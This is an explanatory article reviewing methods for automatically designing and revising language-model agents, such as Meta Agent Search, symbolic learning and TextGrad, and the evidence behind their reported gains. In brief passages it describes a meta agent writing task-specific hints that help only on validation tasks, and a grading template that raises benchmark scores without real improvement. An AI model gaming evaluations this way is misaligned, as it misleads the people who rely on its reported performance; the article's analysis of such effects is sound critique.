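# Automated design of AI agents by repeated self-improvement, and the iterations, data and evaluation it needs

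## What does it mean to design an agent automatically?

In automated agent design, a language model writes, tests and revises the software that turns a language model into an agent. A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that responds to text with text. An agent combines one or more calls to such a model with software that supplies instructions, runs tools, stores notes between calls and stops the process when the work is finished. Engineers usually write that software by hand. Since 2024, a growing number of researchers have instead used a second program, also driven by a language model, that proposes a complete design, tests it on a set of tasks and uses the results to propose another.

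The software around the model is called the harness, or in some papers the scaffold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, counts everything except the model as harness and dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. The contents vary, but *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives a typical list: prompts, tools and their descriptions, the control flow that orders the steps, checks that run automatically at set points, and settings such as which model to call. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats even a single model call with no outside action as a degenerate agent. So no sharp line separates wording a prompt from designing an agent, and the first automatic searches changed only the wording of prompts.

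### A small agent and its parts

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built a small agent. Its control code sends a task to a model and gets back a draft, then asks the same model for specific criticism of that draft. Next, it sends the model the whole history of drafts and criticism and asks for a revision. The code repeats the criticism and revision until a stopping condition is met, for at most four rounds. This fixed order of calls is the agent's workflow. In one example, the draft is a short program that adds the integers from 1 to N in a loop. When asked for criticism, the model points out that the loop is slow and suggests the formula N(N+1)/2, which it then uses in the revision.

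Somebody chose every part of this agent and could have chosen differently. The wording of the prompts affects the score. On a task of rewriting text to reverse its sentiment, the agent scored 43.2 when the second prompt asked for specific criticism, 31.2 when it asked for generic criticism, and zero when the agent revised without criticism. The stop rule matters too. On a task of writing a sentence containing up to thirty given concepts, scores rose from 29.0 for the first draft to 40.3 after one revision and 49.7 after three, so stopping after one revision would have lost nearly half the gain.

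On mathematics, the design barely helped, raising GPT-4's score from 92.9 to 93.1. The model was poor at finding its own errors, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's criticism was that everything looked good. Madaan and colleagues got a gain of more than five points when an outside source flagged wrong answers, which amounts to adding a tool. A designer can also change the order of steps, ask for five drafts and take a vote, or drop the criticism altogether. Dropping it is sometimes better. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), a Self-Refine agent using GPT-3.5 scored 59.2 out of 100 on reading comprehension, against 64.2 for an agent that reasons once and answers. A workflow that helps on one kind of task can hurt on another, and it is hard to predict which without testing.

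None of these changes alters the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to a given text. *ADIAS* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a recent method for revising harnesses, explains that this approach is practical because weights often stay fixed once a model is in use, while the harness can still be edited. Keeping the model constant also makes experiments easier to interpret, since any gain must come from the harness.

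### Search space, search algorithm, evaluation function

Hu and colleagues framed the choice among designs as an optimisation problem with three parts. The search space is the set of designs that the method can express. A search that can change only the three prompts of the small agent above will never find the version with five drafts and a vote. The search algorithm determines how the method explores that space. It has to divide its effort between refining designs that already score well and trying unfamiliar ones, because a search that only refines can get stuck. In most of the methods relevant here, a language model proposes the designs, and that model, or an agent built on it, is usually called the meta agent. The evaluation function measures how good a design is, usually by its accuracy, though Hu and colleagues also list cost, speed and safety.

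Write h for a design, H for the search space, x₁ to xₙ for a set of tasks, and R(h, x) for the score of design h on task x, for example 1 if it solves the task and 0 if it fails. The search then looks for

h* = arg max over h in H of (1/n) · Σᵢ R(h, xᵢ)

that is, the design with the highest average score on the n tasks. Those tasks form the validation set. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so the version in Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, allows several runs per task and averages over them all. No search tries every h in H, of course. In practice the "arg max" ranges over the few dozen designs that the meta agent happened to propose.

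### Why the winner needs fresh tasks

A designer wants a high average on all tasks of the same kind, including those nobody has posed yet. The average on the validation set only estimates this, and the winner's validation score tends to be too high. Suppose a search produces 25 designs, each of which truly solves half of all tasks, and scores them on 20 tasks. If their successes are independent, the best of the 25 will usually solve 14 or more, scoring at least 70% when its true average is 50%. Proposing more designs makes the exaggeration worse. The score can also mislead when a meta agent reads the validation tasks and the failures on them, because it can write hints into the harness that help only on those tasks.

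A test set, made up of tasks not used in the search, removes both distortions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, found that accuracy on the tasks used in their search was often 5% to 20% higher than accuracy on test tasks. They did not think this invalidated the search, because if every candidate's score is inflated by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same. In their experiments, scores on separate validation questions rose and fell with the scores used to guide the search. This is a fair defence of choosing the winner by its search score, but reporting that score would still overstate the winner's accuracy.

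The separation between validation and test questions is easy to weaken in practice. In one experiment on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, Hu and colleagues used 20 validation questions and 60 test questions, and ran every agent five times on each set. Repeating the runs averages out the model's randomness but doesn't make 20 questions more representative. Hu and colleagues later used test accuracy to pick three of the resulting agents to try with other models, so the test questions influenced the selection.

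A gain on the tasks a search has used is weak evidence of a gain on new ones. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a project page for a method that revises coding agents, reports a rise from 69.7 to 77.0 on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, with the model unchanged. It also reports strong generalisation to other tasks and models. Wang and colleagues ran the same method on a corrected edition of the benchmark, but split its 89 tasks into 45 for revising the harness, 10 for picking the best version and 34 for the final test. The average test score across three models was 63.2 both before and after the search. This does not directly refute the original figure, because they switched off the component that looks up existing harnesses from outside sources and allowed only five rounds.

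Papers label these sets inconsistently. Wang et al. and Jiang et al. use "training set" for the tasks that inform revisions and "validation" only for the tasks used to pick the winning design. Others use a single set for both purposes. Here, "validation set" means all tasks used to score or select designs during the search.

### From neural networks to prompts to whole agents

The three-part formulation comes from neural architecture search, the automatic choice of a neural network's layers and connections. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divided that field into search space, search strategy and performance estimation, and traced its evolutionary branch back to 1989. The field became mainstream after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published competitive results in 2017, using 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks. Much of that computation went into training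 each candidate network before it could be scored. A new harness needs no training, so it can run as soon as it is written.

Two of the older field's findings carry over. Building human knowledge into the search space makes the search easier, but it can also rule out designs that no human has thought of. Sophisticated search methods also did not always do much better than random search. In one comparison that Elsken and colleagues cite, random search reached an error of about 4% on a standard image benchmark, while evolution and reinforcement learning reached about 3.5%.

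Prompt optimisers brought the idea to language models. In OPRO, the method of Yang and colleagues, a model receives the best 20 instructions found so far, listed in ascending order of score, together with three sample problems. It writes eight new instructions. The program scores each one on a fixed sample of problems, adds it to the list and repeats the process. On grade-school word problems, changing only the instruction raised the score of Google's PaLM 2-L model from 34.0 with no instruction to 71.8 with "Let's think step by step" and 80.2 with OPRO's best instruction, which began "Take a deep breath". It was hard to guess which wording would work. An instruction that blended two others, which had scored 71.8 and 60.5, scored only 49.4.

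*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) went a step further by also revising its method of improving prompts. It kept a population of prompts and scored each on a random batch of 100 training questions. It repeatedly drew two members of the population and overwrote the worse one with a mutated copy of the better. A language model made the mutations by following written instructions, which were also mutated. Promptbreeder reached 83.9 on the same word problems. The workflow around the prompts remained fixed at two calls in succession.

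In 2024, Hu and colleagues introduced a search space that covered the whole design of an agent. They represented the entire agent as program code and let a meta agent rewrite any of it, in an algorithm they named Meta Agent Search. They chose code because a general-purpose programming language can in theory express any agent, language models are trained extensively on code, and people can read the result. Earlier systems had automated parts of the design. DSPy tuned the components of a model-calling program, GPTSwarm rearranged the connections between model calls, and agent symbolic learning, also from 2024, tried to revise prompts, tools and workflow together. The survey *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Madžar and Mekterović, 2026), which shares its main title with the paper by Hu and colleagues, also lists STOP, a 2023 system that rewrote its own improvement code. Hu and colleagues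 call their approach "unexplored", which overstates how much it differed from this earlier work.

In Hu and colleagues' own comparison, searching over whole designs scored 53.4 on a multilingual mathematics benchmark, against 30.6 for OPRO's prompt-only search. On graduate-level science questions the scores were 34.6 and 32.9, a difference well within the margin of error. Madžar and Mekterović qualify the theoretical argument for the wider space, because even if a language can express every program, the meta agent proposes only the sort of code its training inclines it to write. They also describe a trade-off in which each widening of the space admits better designs but makes them harder to find.

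### The common loop

Most of these methods share one loop, whatever they allow to change. For the draft, criticise and revise agent, with school mathematics problems as the validation set, the search begins by running this seed design on every problem and storing its code and score in an archive. The meta agent reads the archive and proposes a new design. If it also has the execution logs, it might find that the criticism step keeps approving wrong answers, and write a version that recomputes each answer with a short program. The search then runs the new version on the validation problems. New code often crashes, so Hu and colleagues let their meta agent attempt a repair up to five times. The new design and its results are added to the archive, which the meta agent reads before proposing the next design. Each round of proposing, testing and archiving a design is one iteration.

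The new design may well be worse than the old one, but the archive keeps the earlier versions, and any of them can still be chosen at the end. When the budget runs out, the search returns the design with the best validation score, and the experimenters run it on the test set.

Methods differ considerably in what they store in the archive. OPRO stores each instruction with its score. Wang and colleagues keep full logs of each attempt and have a model summarise them, while Jiang and colleagues add a running list of recurring failures and the repairs tried for each. All of these methods require running agents many times. In the ARC experiment, 25 iterations on 20 questions with five repeats came to 2,500 agent runs on the validation set alone, and one run can involve several model calls.

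How many iterations are worth running is an open question, and practice varies widely. Fernando and colleagues report that APE, a prompt optimiser from 2022, saw quality stabilise after three rounds, and that its developers abandoned iteration. OPRO runs for 200 steps by default. Hu and colleagues stopped at 25 or 30 iterations, and Jiang and colleagues stopped at 10.

The amount of data needed is just as unsettled. OPRO used a sample of about 260 word problems, more than ten times the 20 puzzles that Hu and colleagues used for ARC. Either way, someone has to supply tasks with known answers, and no such collection exists for many of the jobs people would like an agent to do.

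The remaining part is the evaluation signal, the information the search uses to judge how good a design is. A score can rank two designs without showing why one failed, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is expensive and ignores most of what the logs contain. Written criticism provides more information and needs no answer key, but it can be wrong, as the mathematics results for Self-Refine showed. Wang and colleagues tried revising harnesses on Terminal-Bench using only the model's own interpretation of its attempts, without test results. The revised harnesses averaged 67.4, slightly below the original harness's 68.2.

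## How does a meta agent program new agents?

In Meta Agent Search, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2024, designing an agent means writing one Python function. A fixed program prompts a language model to write this function, runs the resulting code on the validation set, and saves the code with its score.

### What the meta agent has to write

Hu and colleagues gave the meta agent a framework of fewer than 100 lines, not counting comments, because they thought it inefficient for the agent to program everything from scratch, including the code that contacts the language model. The framework sends prompts, retries when the provider limits the rate of requests, and converts each reply into named fields such as "thinking" and "answer". A design can use any number of modules, each calling the model with its own role (for example "Physics Expert") and its own temperature, the setting that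 controls how much the replies vary. The framework labels every piece of text with the module that produced it and assembles the labelled pieces into the next prompt, so passing one module's criticism to another takes a single line of code.

The meta agent writes only the function named "forward", which takes in a task and returns an answer. The function can use loops, conditions, tools and any number of model calls. For example, an agent that drafts, criticises and revises an answer takes about 30 lines, with a loop that runs up to five times and stops early if the critic marks the answer as correct.

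### One iteration

The archive normally starts with hand-designed agents and their scores. For the ARC puzzles, it started with five agents. Chain-of-thought reasons step by step and answers once. Self-consistency draws five such answers and combines them, for instance by majority vote. Self-Refine repeatedly criticizes and revises its answer. In LLM Debate, modules with different roles argue for two rounds. Quality-Diversity deliberately collects different answers, then combines them. For the other benchmarks, Hu and colleagues added one agent that first identifies the principles a question involves and another that first picks an expert role.

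Each iteration starts with a long prompt containing a description of the domain with a sample question, the framework's code, examples of common coding mistakes, and the whole archive. The prompt instructs the meta agent to raise the score by proposing "interestingly new" agents, to look for lessons in the earlier designs, and to take inspiration from academic papers. The meta agent replies with the reasoning behind its design, a name for the design, and the code.

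Hu and colleagues explain "interesting" only as "novel or worthwhile". They borrowed the idea from research on open-ended search, which relies on what a language model has learned about what people find interesting because nobody has a good formula for it. As a result, the balance between refining good designs and trying unfamiliar ones depends largely on the wording of a prompt. The search algorithm has no rule for picking a parent design or removing weak designs from the archive, and Hu and colleagues describe it as relatively simple.

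The meta agent then does two rounds of self-reflection before any code runs. In the first, it compares its proposal with the earlier designs in the archive, replaces the proposal if it is too similar to one of them, and looks for errors and redundant steps. In the second, it checks the code against the examples of common mistakes. The program then runs the function inside an isolated container, since machine-written code can do damage by accident. If the code crashes, the program returns the error message and the meta agent tries to repair the function while keeping the same idea. The published description allows five repairs. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reran the method with newer models and allowed three, which it gives as the limit in the original code.

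Finally, the program scores the design and adds its code and score to the archive. The archive doesn't record which questions the design got wrong, so when one design beats another, the meta agent has to infer the reason from their code and scores alone.

### Being able to express a design does not mean finding it

The claim that code can express any agent rests on Python being Turing complete, which means a Python program can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Methods that represent an agent as a graph search for good connections between a fixed set of node types, so they can't produce a design that needs any other type.

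This argument shows that the search space contains good designs, but gives no reason to expect that 25 or 30 attempts will find them. According to the emptysqua.re blog post *review automated design of agentic systems*, the method gives up gradients in exchange for its breadth. If a graph has numerical weights on its connections, simple mathematics can produce a gradient, which estimates which small change would raise the score. Program code has no such gradient, so progress depends on the meta agent guessing well.

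A meta agent may return to much the same ideas each time it searches, and so cover little of the space of possible designs. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapted Meta Agent Search and one other existing method to agents that navigate buildings or handle objects in simulators, and added a third, new method. The space of possible designs was infinite, so each search started from a published agent and looked for improvements near it. The researchers then repeated some of the searches with the same model and starting point, in separate sessions with no shared memory. The lists of edits overlapped by more than 75%. For one navigation agent, 18 of 20 edits were the same, though the searches found them in a different order.

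Those ideas also tend to be familiar. The blogger at emptysqua.re notes that the discovered agents closely resemble human institutions such as peer review, editorial boards and committees. Hu and colleagues' search found one agent for science questions in which a physicist, a chemist, a biologist and a generalist each answer the question. Critics from the other three fields review each answer, the four revise, and a final module decides, for a total of 21 model calls. Every part of this agent was already in the literature, and most parts were in the starting archive, though the combination may be new.

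### The search on ARC

In the original 2024 experiments, Hu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 as the meta agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 to execute the designs. For ARC, they chose easy puzzles with grids no larger than five by five. An agent had to write a program that turned each example's input grid into its output grid, then apply the program to a new grid. They added two tools to the framework, one that tests a program on the examples and one that applies it to the new grid.

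After 25 iterations, the best discovered agent solved 13.7% of the 60 test questions, averaged over five runs. The best hand-designed agent, self-consistency, solved 8.0%. The difference is about 17 correct answers out of 300 attempts, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

The meta agent named the winner "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent". It works as follows:

1. Five modules each write a candidate program, and the agent keeps those that pass at least one worked example.
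2. A module gives "human-like" feedback on each survivor, with attention to common mistakes.
3. Three more modules, in the roles of efficiency, readability and simplicity experts, comment on each survivor.
4. The agent merges all the feedback and revises each program three times, testing each revision on the worked examples.
5. It takes the three programs that pass the most examples and asks a last module to write the final one.

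If all five candidates survive the first test, one puzzle takes 41 model calls. A single chain-of-thought answer takes one.

Hu and colleagues trace this design through the archive. In iteration 3, the meta agent wrote an agent that generates several answers, refines them and combines the best, and later designs tended to reuse that pattern. The meta agent introduced diverse feedback in iteration 5, experts who judge particular traits in iteration 11, and simulated human feedback in iteration 12. None of these last three ideas scored well immediately, but the winning agent combined them. Hu and colleagues call these ideas stepping stones and compare the process to crossover in evolution, where offspring mix their parents' traits.

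The history suggests that the ideas caused the improvement, but it cannot prove it. ARC checks only whether the output grid is right, so it is odd that experts on efficiency and readability should help. The blogger at emptysqua.re raises this objection and asks for an ablation, which Hu and colleagues did not report. An ablation removes the parts one at a time to see which ones matter.

To avoid repetition, the published code splits the experts' merged feedback into single words, discards duplicates and joins the rest in arbitrary order, so the module that revises the programs receives jumbled words instead of sentences. An agent with this flaw still came first, which is a further reason to doubt that the experts' advice contributed much. The gain may have come from writing up to 20 programs per puzzle and testing each on the worked examples. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*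 (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) also provides evidence against the broader claim that later designs build on earlier ones. It found that a meta agent shown only the seed agents did better on average than one shown the full archive.

The way the winning agent was chosen is also a problem. Hu and colleagues evaluated every discovered agent on the test questions and plotted those scores. They confirmed to Jwalapuram and colleagues that their results came from these evaluations. According to Jwalapuram and colleagues, the reported agent is the one with the highest test score. With a margin of error this wide, the best of 25 equally good agents could beat their common average by as much as four points through luck. The reported advantage on ARC is 5.7 points, so much of it could come from picking the highest scorer.

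### Reading, mathematics and science questions

Hu and colleagues ran a separate search of 30 iterations for each of four question-answering benchmarks. DROP has questions about a passage that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. MGSM has school mathematics problems in several languages. MMLU covers general knowledge across many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each search used 128 validation questions and 800 test questions, except the one on GPQA. The version of GPQA they used has only 198 questions, so they took 32 for validation and 166 for testing. They ran every agent five times on these questions.

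| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Search with seeded archive | Search with empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1 score) | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 73.9 ± 0.9 |
| MGSM (% correct) | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 67.5 ± 3.3 |
| MMLU (% correct) | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 68.5 ± 3.3 |
| GPQA (% correct) | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 32.7 ± 3.2 |

The F1 score gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

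The gains on reading and mathematics are far too large to come from picking an agent that scored well by luck, but luck might explain most of the gains on MMLU and GPQA. If Hu and colleagues picked the best agents on these two benchmarks by test score as well, the best of 30 equally good agents could have come out about three points ahead by chance, which is close to the whole reported gain.

Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer many MMLU and GPQA questions, so no arrangement of calls to it could help. On DROP and MGSM it had the knowledge but made mistakes, which a good workflow can catch. The sample MMLU question in their prompt, which asks for the name of a W-shaped constellation in the northern sky, fits this explanation. The agents could not search the web, and if a model has never learned about Cassiopeia, calling it more times will not supply the answer.

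Hu and colleagues expected the knowledge problem to diminish as models improved. On GPQA, better models have not helped the search. Jwalapuram and colleagues ran Meta Agent Search on the same split of 32 and 166 questions, with GPT-4o both designing and executing the agents. The agents averaged 44.4%, compared with 53.4% for a single chain-of-thought answer and 54.6% for a vote over five answers. With GPT-5, the search reached 85.2% and the vote 87.4%. Jwalapuram and colleagues report the best baseline score they observed across several set-ups, which favours the baselines somewhat, but this is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap with GPT-4o.

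### Moving an agent to other tasks

To test whether the designs generalize beyond the tasks used in the search, Hu and colleagues ran the three best agents from the MGSM search on other benchmarks, still with GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems in English, the best of the three scored 69.5%, against 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. On a version with harder numbers, the scores were 31.2% and 18.0%. The advantage was smaller on two easier sets, with scores of 82.6% against 78.5% on one and 91.8% against 89.2% on the other.

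The hand-designed agents' scores on GSM8K look low for the period, given that PaLM 2-L reached 71.8 with only the prompt "Let's think step by step". The comparison is loose because PaLM 2-L is a different model, but weak baselines make it easier for any new design to show a large improvement.

Outside mathematics the results are mixed. All three agents beat the hand-designed ones on DROP, scoring between 70.4 and 71.9 against 65.8, although the agent found by searching on DROP itself scored 79.4. On MMLU, one scored higher than the best hand-designed agent and two scored lower. The lowest, at 62.4%, was the "Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture", which had come first on MGSM. On GPQA, all three fell below the best hand-designed agent, scoring between 28.6% and 29.9% against 31.6%. Hu and colleagues describe this as matching the baselines, which is fair given the margins of error, but the scores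 show no advantage.

They also tried three ARC agents with other models. With GPT-4 running the agents, all three beat the best hand-designed agents, scoring 30.0%, 32.3% and 37.0% against 23.0%. With Claude Sonnet, two only roughly matched Self-Refine, at 38.7% and 39.7% against 39.3%, while the third reached 48.3%. With the smaller Claude Haiku, the three scored 5.0%, 8.3% and 9.7% against 6.3%.

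The agent that scored highest with GPT-3.5 in the original search came last of the three on every other model. The agent that did best on those models had a simpler feedback mechanism and did more refinement. Hu and colleagues infer that GPT-3.5 was poor at judging its own answers and needed elaborate feedback, while stronger models did not. But the three agents had scored 13.7%, 13.3% and 12.7% with GPT-3.5, so their original order may have been due to chance.

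### Agents that take many steps

In all of these benchmarks, the agent receives a question and gives one answer, a limit that Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Many practical agents act, observe the result and act again. Zhou and colleagues tested Meta Agent Search on such agents, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the meta agent and GPT-5 mini running most of the designs. Unlike the original, their version could open files and read logs of each attempt. They ran 20 iterations per search and tested the selected designs on episodes that the search had not used.

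For MapGPT, an agent that follows written directions through a building, the success rate rose from 39.4% to 44.4%. For ExploreEQA, which explores a building to answer a question about it, the search found nothing better than the starting design. For SmartWay, another navigation agent, the selected design gained 4 points during the search but lost 9 on fresh episodes, falling from 27.7% to 18.7%.

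In an ablation, Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to sampling three times and voting on the next step, a method closely related to self-consistency. Adding it alone lowered SmartWay's score by 7 points. The method is nearly always safe for answering questions, but it was harmful in navigation, and the scores during the search had not revealed this.

### What one search can show

Hu and colleagues repeated the searches on the four question-answering benchmarks with an empty archive, giving the meta agent only the framework and the instructions. The agents it designed still beat every hand-designed agent. Seeding the archive helped on DROP and made little difference on MMLU and GPQA, but on MGSM the search scored 67.5% without seed agents and 53.4% with them. Hu and colleagues suggest that without familiar patterns to copy, the meta agent explored a wider range of strategies, and that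 this variety helps in mathematics.

That may be right, but a simpler possibility is that the reported scores differ by chance. Each condition was searched only once, and two searches with identical settings can produce different agents. The confidence intervals don't cover this variation between searches, because they reflect only how precisely the test measured one finished agent.

El and colleagues ran three searches per condition on the same four benchmarks, which gives some idea of how much results vary between searches. On MGSM, searches that used the full archive averaged 41.2% on the test questions, with a spread between runs of 4.8 points. Searches that showed the meta agent only the seeds averaged 51.8%, with a spread of 7.6 points. With that much variation, two single searches would often differ by seven to ten points by chance. A gap of 14 points is larger, but not enough to establish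 that an empty archive is better for mathematics.

The same caution applies to the main results. When El and colleagues repeated the original method with the full archive, it beat the best seed agent by 7.1 points on DROP (13.6 in the original paper), 2.8 on MGSM (14.4) and 3.4 on MMLU (3.7). On GPQA it scored 0.3 points below the best seed agent, where the original paper reported a gain of 3.0. The gain on reading comprehension (DROP) was therefore about half the original, and the gain on mathematics (MGSM) about a fifth. Three runs are still few, and El and colleagues say that the expense kept them from doing more.

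Several sources of randomness build on one another. The executing model gives different answers to the same prompt, and an early error can spread through an agent's later steps. The meta agent can propose different designs from the same archive, and a lucky score early in the search can change what the meta agent proposes in every later iteration. Running an agent five times on each question averages out the first two effects but not the last two.

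A single search can show that a good agent exists, because anyone can run the resulting code on new questions, but it gives a much poorer estimate of how well the method usually performs. *MetaAgent-X* (2026), which presents a method for training a model to design agents, uses the "Dynamic Role-Playing Architecture" from 2024 as its Meta Agent Search baseline for mathematics, in experiments with small Qwen3 models. That comparison tests one agent, found in one search for GPT-3.5, rather than the method's usual performance. A new search for the Qwen3 models might have found a better or worse agent.

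## How does symbolic learning revise an agent from written feedback?

Agent symbolic learning, another method from 2024, revises a single agent using written criticism of its individual attempts. A language model criticises an attempt, further model calls trace the criticism back through the agent's steps, and the program rewrites the steps accordingly. Meta Agent Search instead programs a new agent in each iteration, and it gives its meta agent the score of each earlier design but no record of what went wrong on any question.

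*Symbolic Learning Enables Self-Evolving Agents*, a page from AIWaves, the company that developed the method, explains symbolic learning by comparing an agent to a neural network. Each step an agent takes transforms the text it receives according to its prompt and tools, just as each layer of a network transforms the numbers it receives according to its weights. The agent's workflow corresponds to the way the layers connect.

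Engineers train a neural network by measuring its error on an example, then working back from the last layer to the first to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. These rates of change make up the gradient, and the backward calculation is called backpropagation. Agent symbolic learning follows the same order of steps but replaces the arithmetic with calls to a language model, whose weights stay fixed.

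### From one attempt to advice for every step

In the forward pass, the agent attempts a task as usual while the program records the input, output, prompt and tool use of each step. This record is the trajectory, τ. A language model then reads the trajectory along with a description of the task, and returns comments and a score. This is the language loss:

L = LLM(P_loss(τ))

P_loss is a template that the program fills in with the trajectory. The backward pass goes through the steps in reverse order. For each step n, a model writes a language gradient, which is advice on how to change that step:

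gₙ = LLM(P_gradient(gₙ₊₁, Iₙ, Oₙ, Pₙ, Tₙ, L))

Here Iₙ and Oₙ are the step's input and output, Pₙ and Tₙ are its prompt and tools, and gₙ₊₁ is the advice already written for the following step. No step follows the last one, so its advice comes from the language loss and that step's own record.

Both formulas are shorthand for filling in a template and sending it to a model. Despite the notation, the method never calculates a derivative. A small enough step against a true gradient is sure to reduce the error on the example it was computed from, whereas a language gradient is a written suggestion about what to change, and following it can make the agent worse.

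An invented agent with two steps shows how the advice travels. The search step reads a question, writes a query and returns a passage. The answer step reads the question and the passage, then writes an answer. The question is "In what year did the author of *Frankenstein* marry?" The search step looks up "Frankenstein year" and finds a passage about the novel, which appeared in 1818. The answer step replies "1818", but the correct answer is 1816. The method might then produce the following texts:

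1. **Language loss:** "This is the year the book came out. The question asks about the author's marriage. Score: 1 out of 10."
2. **Gradient for the answer step:** "The passage does not mention a marriage. The prompt should ask the model to check that the passage contains the requested fact. The previous step needs to supply a passage about the author's life."
3. **Gradient for the search step:** "The query was about the book, but the next step needed facts about its author. The prompt should ask the model to identify the person in question before writing a query."

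A criticism about a wrong year has become advice about writing queries, although it did not mention the search. The last sentence of the answer step's gradient makes the connection by stating a requirement for the step before it. The method's published template requires such a statement at every step. It also calls for general suggestions, because the prompt will have to work on other data and "Search for Mary Shelley" would fix only this question.

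### Rewriting the agent and checking the change

Three optimisers, each a model with its own instructions, turn the advice into changes. The prompt optimiser rewrites the prompt of each step. The tool optimiser edits a tool's description, deletes the tool or creates a new one, using one call to choose the action and another to carry it out. The pipeline optimiser adds, deletes or moves steps in the workflow. For the *Frankenstein* agent, it might insert a step that identifies the author before the search begins.

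Some updates are invalid, for example because the new prompt lacks the slot for the question. The program retries an invalid update up to three times, then discards it. After a valid update, it runs the revised agent on the same example and computes the language loss again. If the score has fallen, the program restores the old agent.

For the two-step agent, one training example takes at least eleven model calls:

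- two to attempt the question
- one for the language loss
- two for the language gradients
- two to rewrite the prompts
- one to review the workflow
- three to repeat the attempt and judge it again.

Changing the search tool would add two more calls. An agent with n steps of one call each needs 4n + 3 calls per example, not counting tool changes and retries.

The rollback check offers limited protection because it runs only the example that prompted the advice, and runs it only once. A bad change can pass if the agent gets the answer right by luck. A new search prompt that fixes the *Frankenstein* question but breaks ten others would also pass.

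Batching reduces the influence of any one example. The program runs the forward pass, loss and backward pass separately for several examples, then gives the optimiser all the advice for a given step at once. The method's "learning rate" is an instruction about how aggressively to edit, whereas in a neural network it is a number that sets how far the weights move. A model can misjudge what counts as a small edit, and even a small edit to a prompt can greatly change the agent's behaviour.

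### Learning with and without correct answers

The model that writes the language loss is given the correct answer in the supervised mode, but in the unsupervised mode it judges the attempt from the task description alone. AIWaves call the resulting agents "self-evolving" because they could keep revising themselves in use, on unlabelled tasks. But a language model then does the work, judges it, advises on it and decides whether to keep the change. If it can't detect a certain kind of mistake, none of these stages will catch it, so the unsupervised mode depends on how reliably models judge.

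Even the supervised loss is a judgement, partly about style. One published template gives 10 out of 10 only to an answer that matches the expected text exactly, apart from capitalization. In its example, the expected answer is the magazine title "BUST". A full sentence naming the magazine is correct, but the template instructs the model to recommend a shorter answer. Advice like this can raise a benchmark score without making the agent any better at finding answers.

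### The results reported in 2024

AIWaves tested the method on three benchmarks with tools switched off. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several documents, MATH has competition math problems, and HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks. The method started from a hand-built agent. AIWaves compared it with several alternatives, including DSPy, which tunes programs that call models.

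| Benchmark and model | Hand-built agent | DSPy | Symbolic learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 (% exact match) | 27 | 35 | 35 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4 (% exact match) | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| MATH, GPT-3.5 (% correct) | 23.8 | 17.3 | 38.8 |
| MATH, GPT-4 (% correct) | 56.0 | 48.4 | 60.7 |
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5 (% correct) | 59.5 | 66.7 | 64.5 |
| HumanEval, GPT-4 (% correct) | 85.0 | 77.3 | 85.8 |

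DSPy beat symbolic learning on HumanEval with GPT-3.5 by about four problems, although the page describes a consistent improvement over every other method. Symbolic learning's gain on MATH was 15 points with GPT-3.5 but under five with GPT-4, and its gain on HumanEval with GPT-4 was about one problem. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to what the method would add to a current model.

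Two further tests used open-ended tasks. One was creative writing, in which the agent received four random sentences and had to write four paragraphs, each ending in one of them. GPT-4 graded the results. Symbolic learning raised the score from 6.0 to 7.4 with GPT-4 as the writer, and from 4.2 to 6.9 with GPT-3.5. The resulting agent planned, wrote and then revised its text, a workflow the method had found automatically.

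The software test consisted of five small games, such as Snake and Flappy Bird, scored from 1 (does not run) to 4 (works as intended). The average rose from 2.4 to 3.8. The published description does not identify who assigned the scores, and five games are too few to support a general claim about software development.

Neither the main paper nor its appendix reports how many training examples the method used or how many updates it made, so readers can't calculate how much training the gains required or compare the method with others given the same amount of training. AIWaves also reported no ablation, so it is unclear how much of the gains came from the backward pass and how much from the changes to the workflow. They observed that simple starting agents worked best and that elaborate ones led to unstable results.

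### TextGrad

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) generalized the same idea in *TextGrad*. They treat any piece of text as a variable, such as a prompt, a program or the written formula of a molecule, and pass criticism back along the connections between variables. Each connection requires at most one extra model call. They call this criticism a gradient and say the term is a metaphor. TextGrad improves the text inside a workflow but, unlike agent symbolic learning, does not change the workflow itself.

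TextGrad improved a prompt for GPT-3.5 over 12 iterations, using the stronger GPT-4o to write feedback on three examples in each. The 36 examples were drawn at random, with repeats. Accuracy on an object-counting task rose from 77.8% to 91.9%, compared with 84.9% for DSPy. TextGrad and DSPy tied on word sorting, at 79.8%, and on school mathematics, at 81.1%.

After each iteration, the new prompt was run on a separate validation set and kept only if the score improved. The set for object counting had 100 questions, so 12 iterations required 1,200 validation runs, compared with 36 training attempts. Most of the work went into testing whether the written advice helped.

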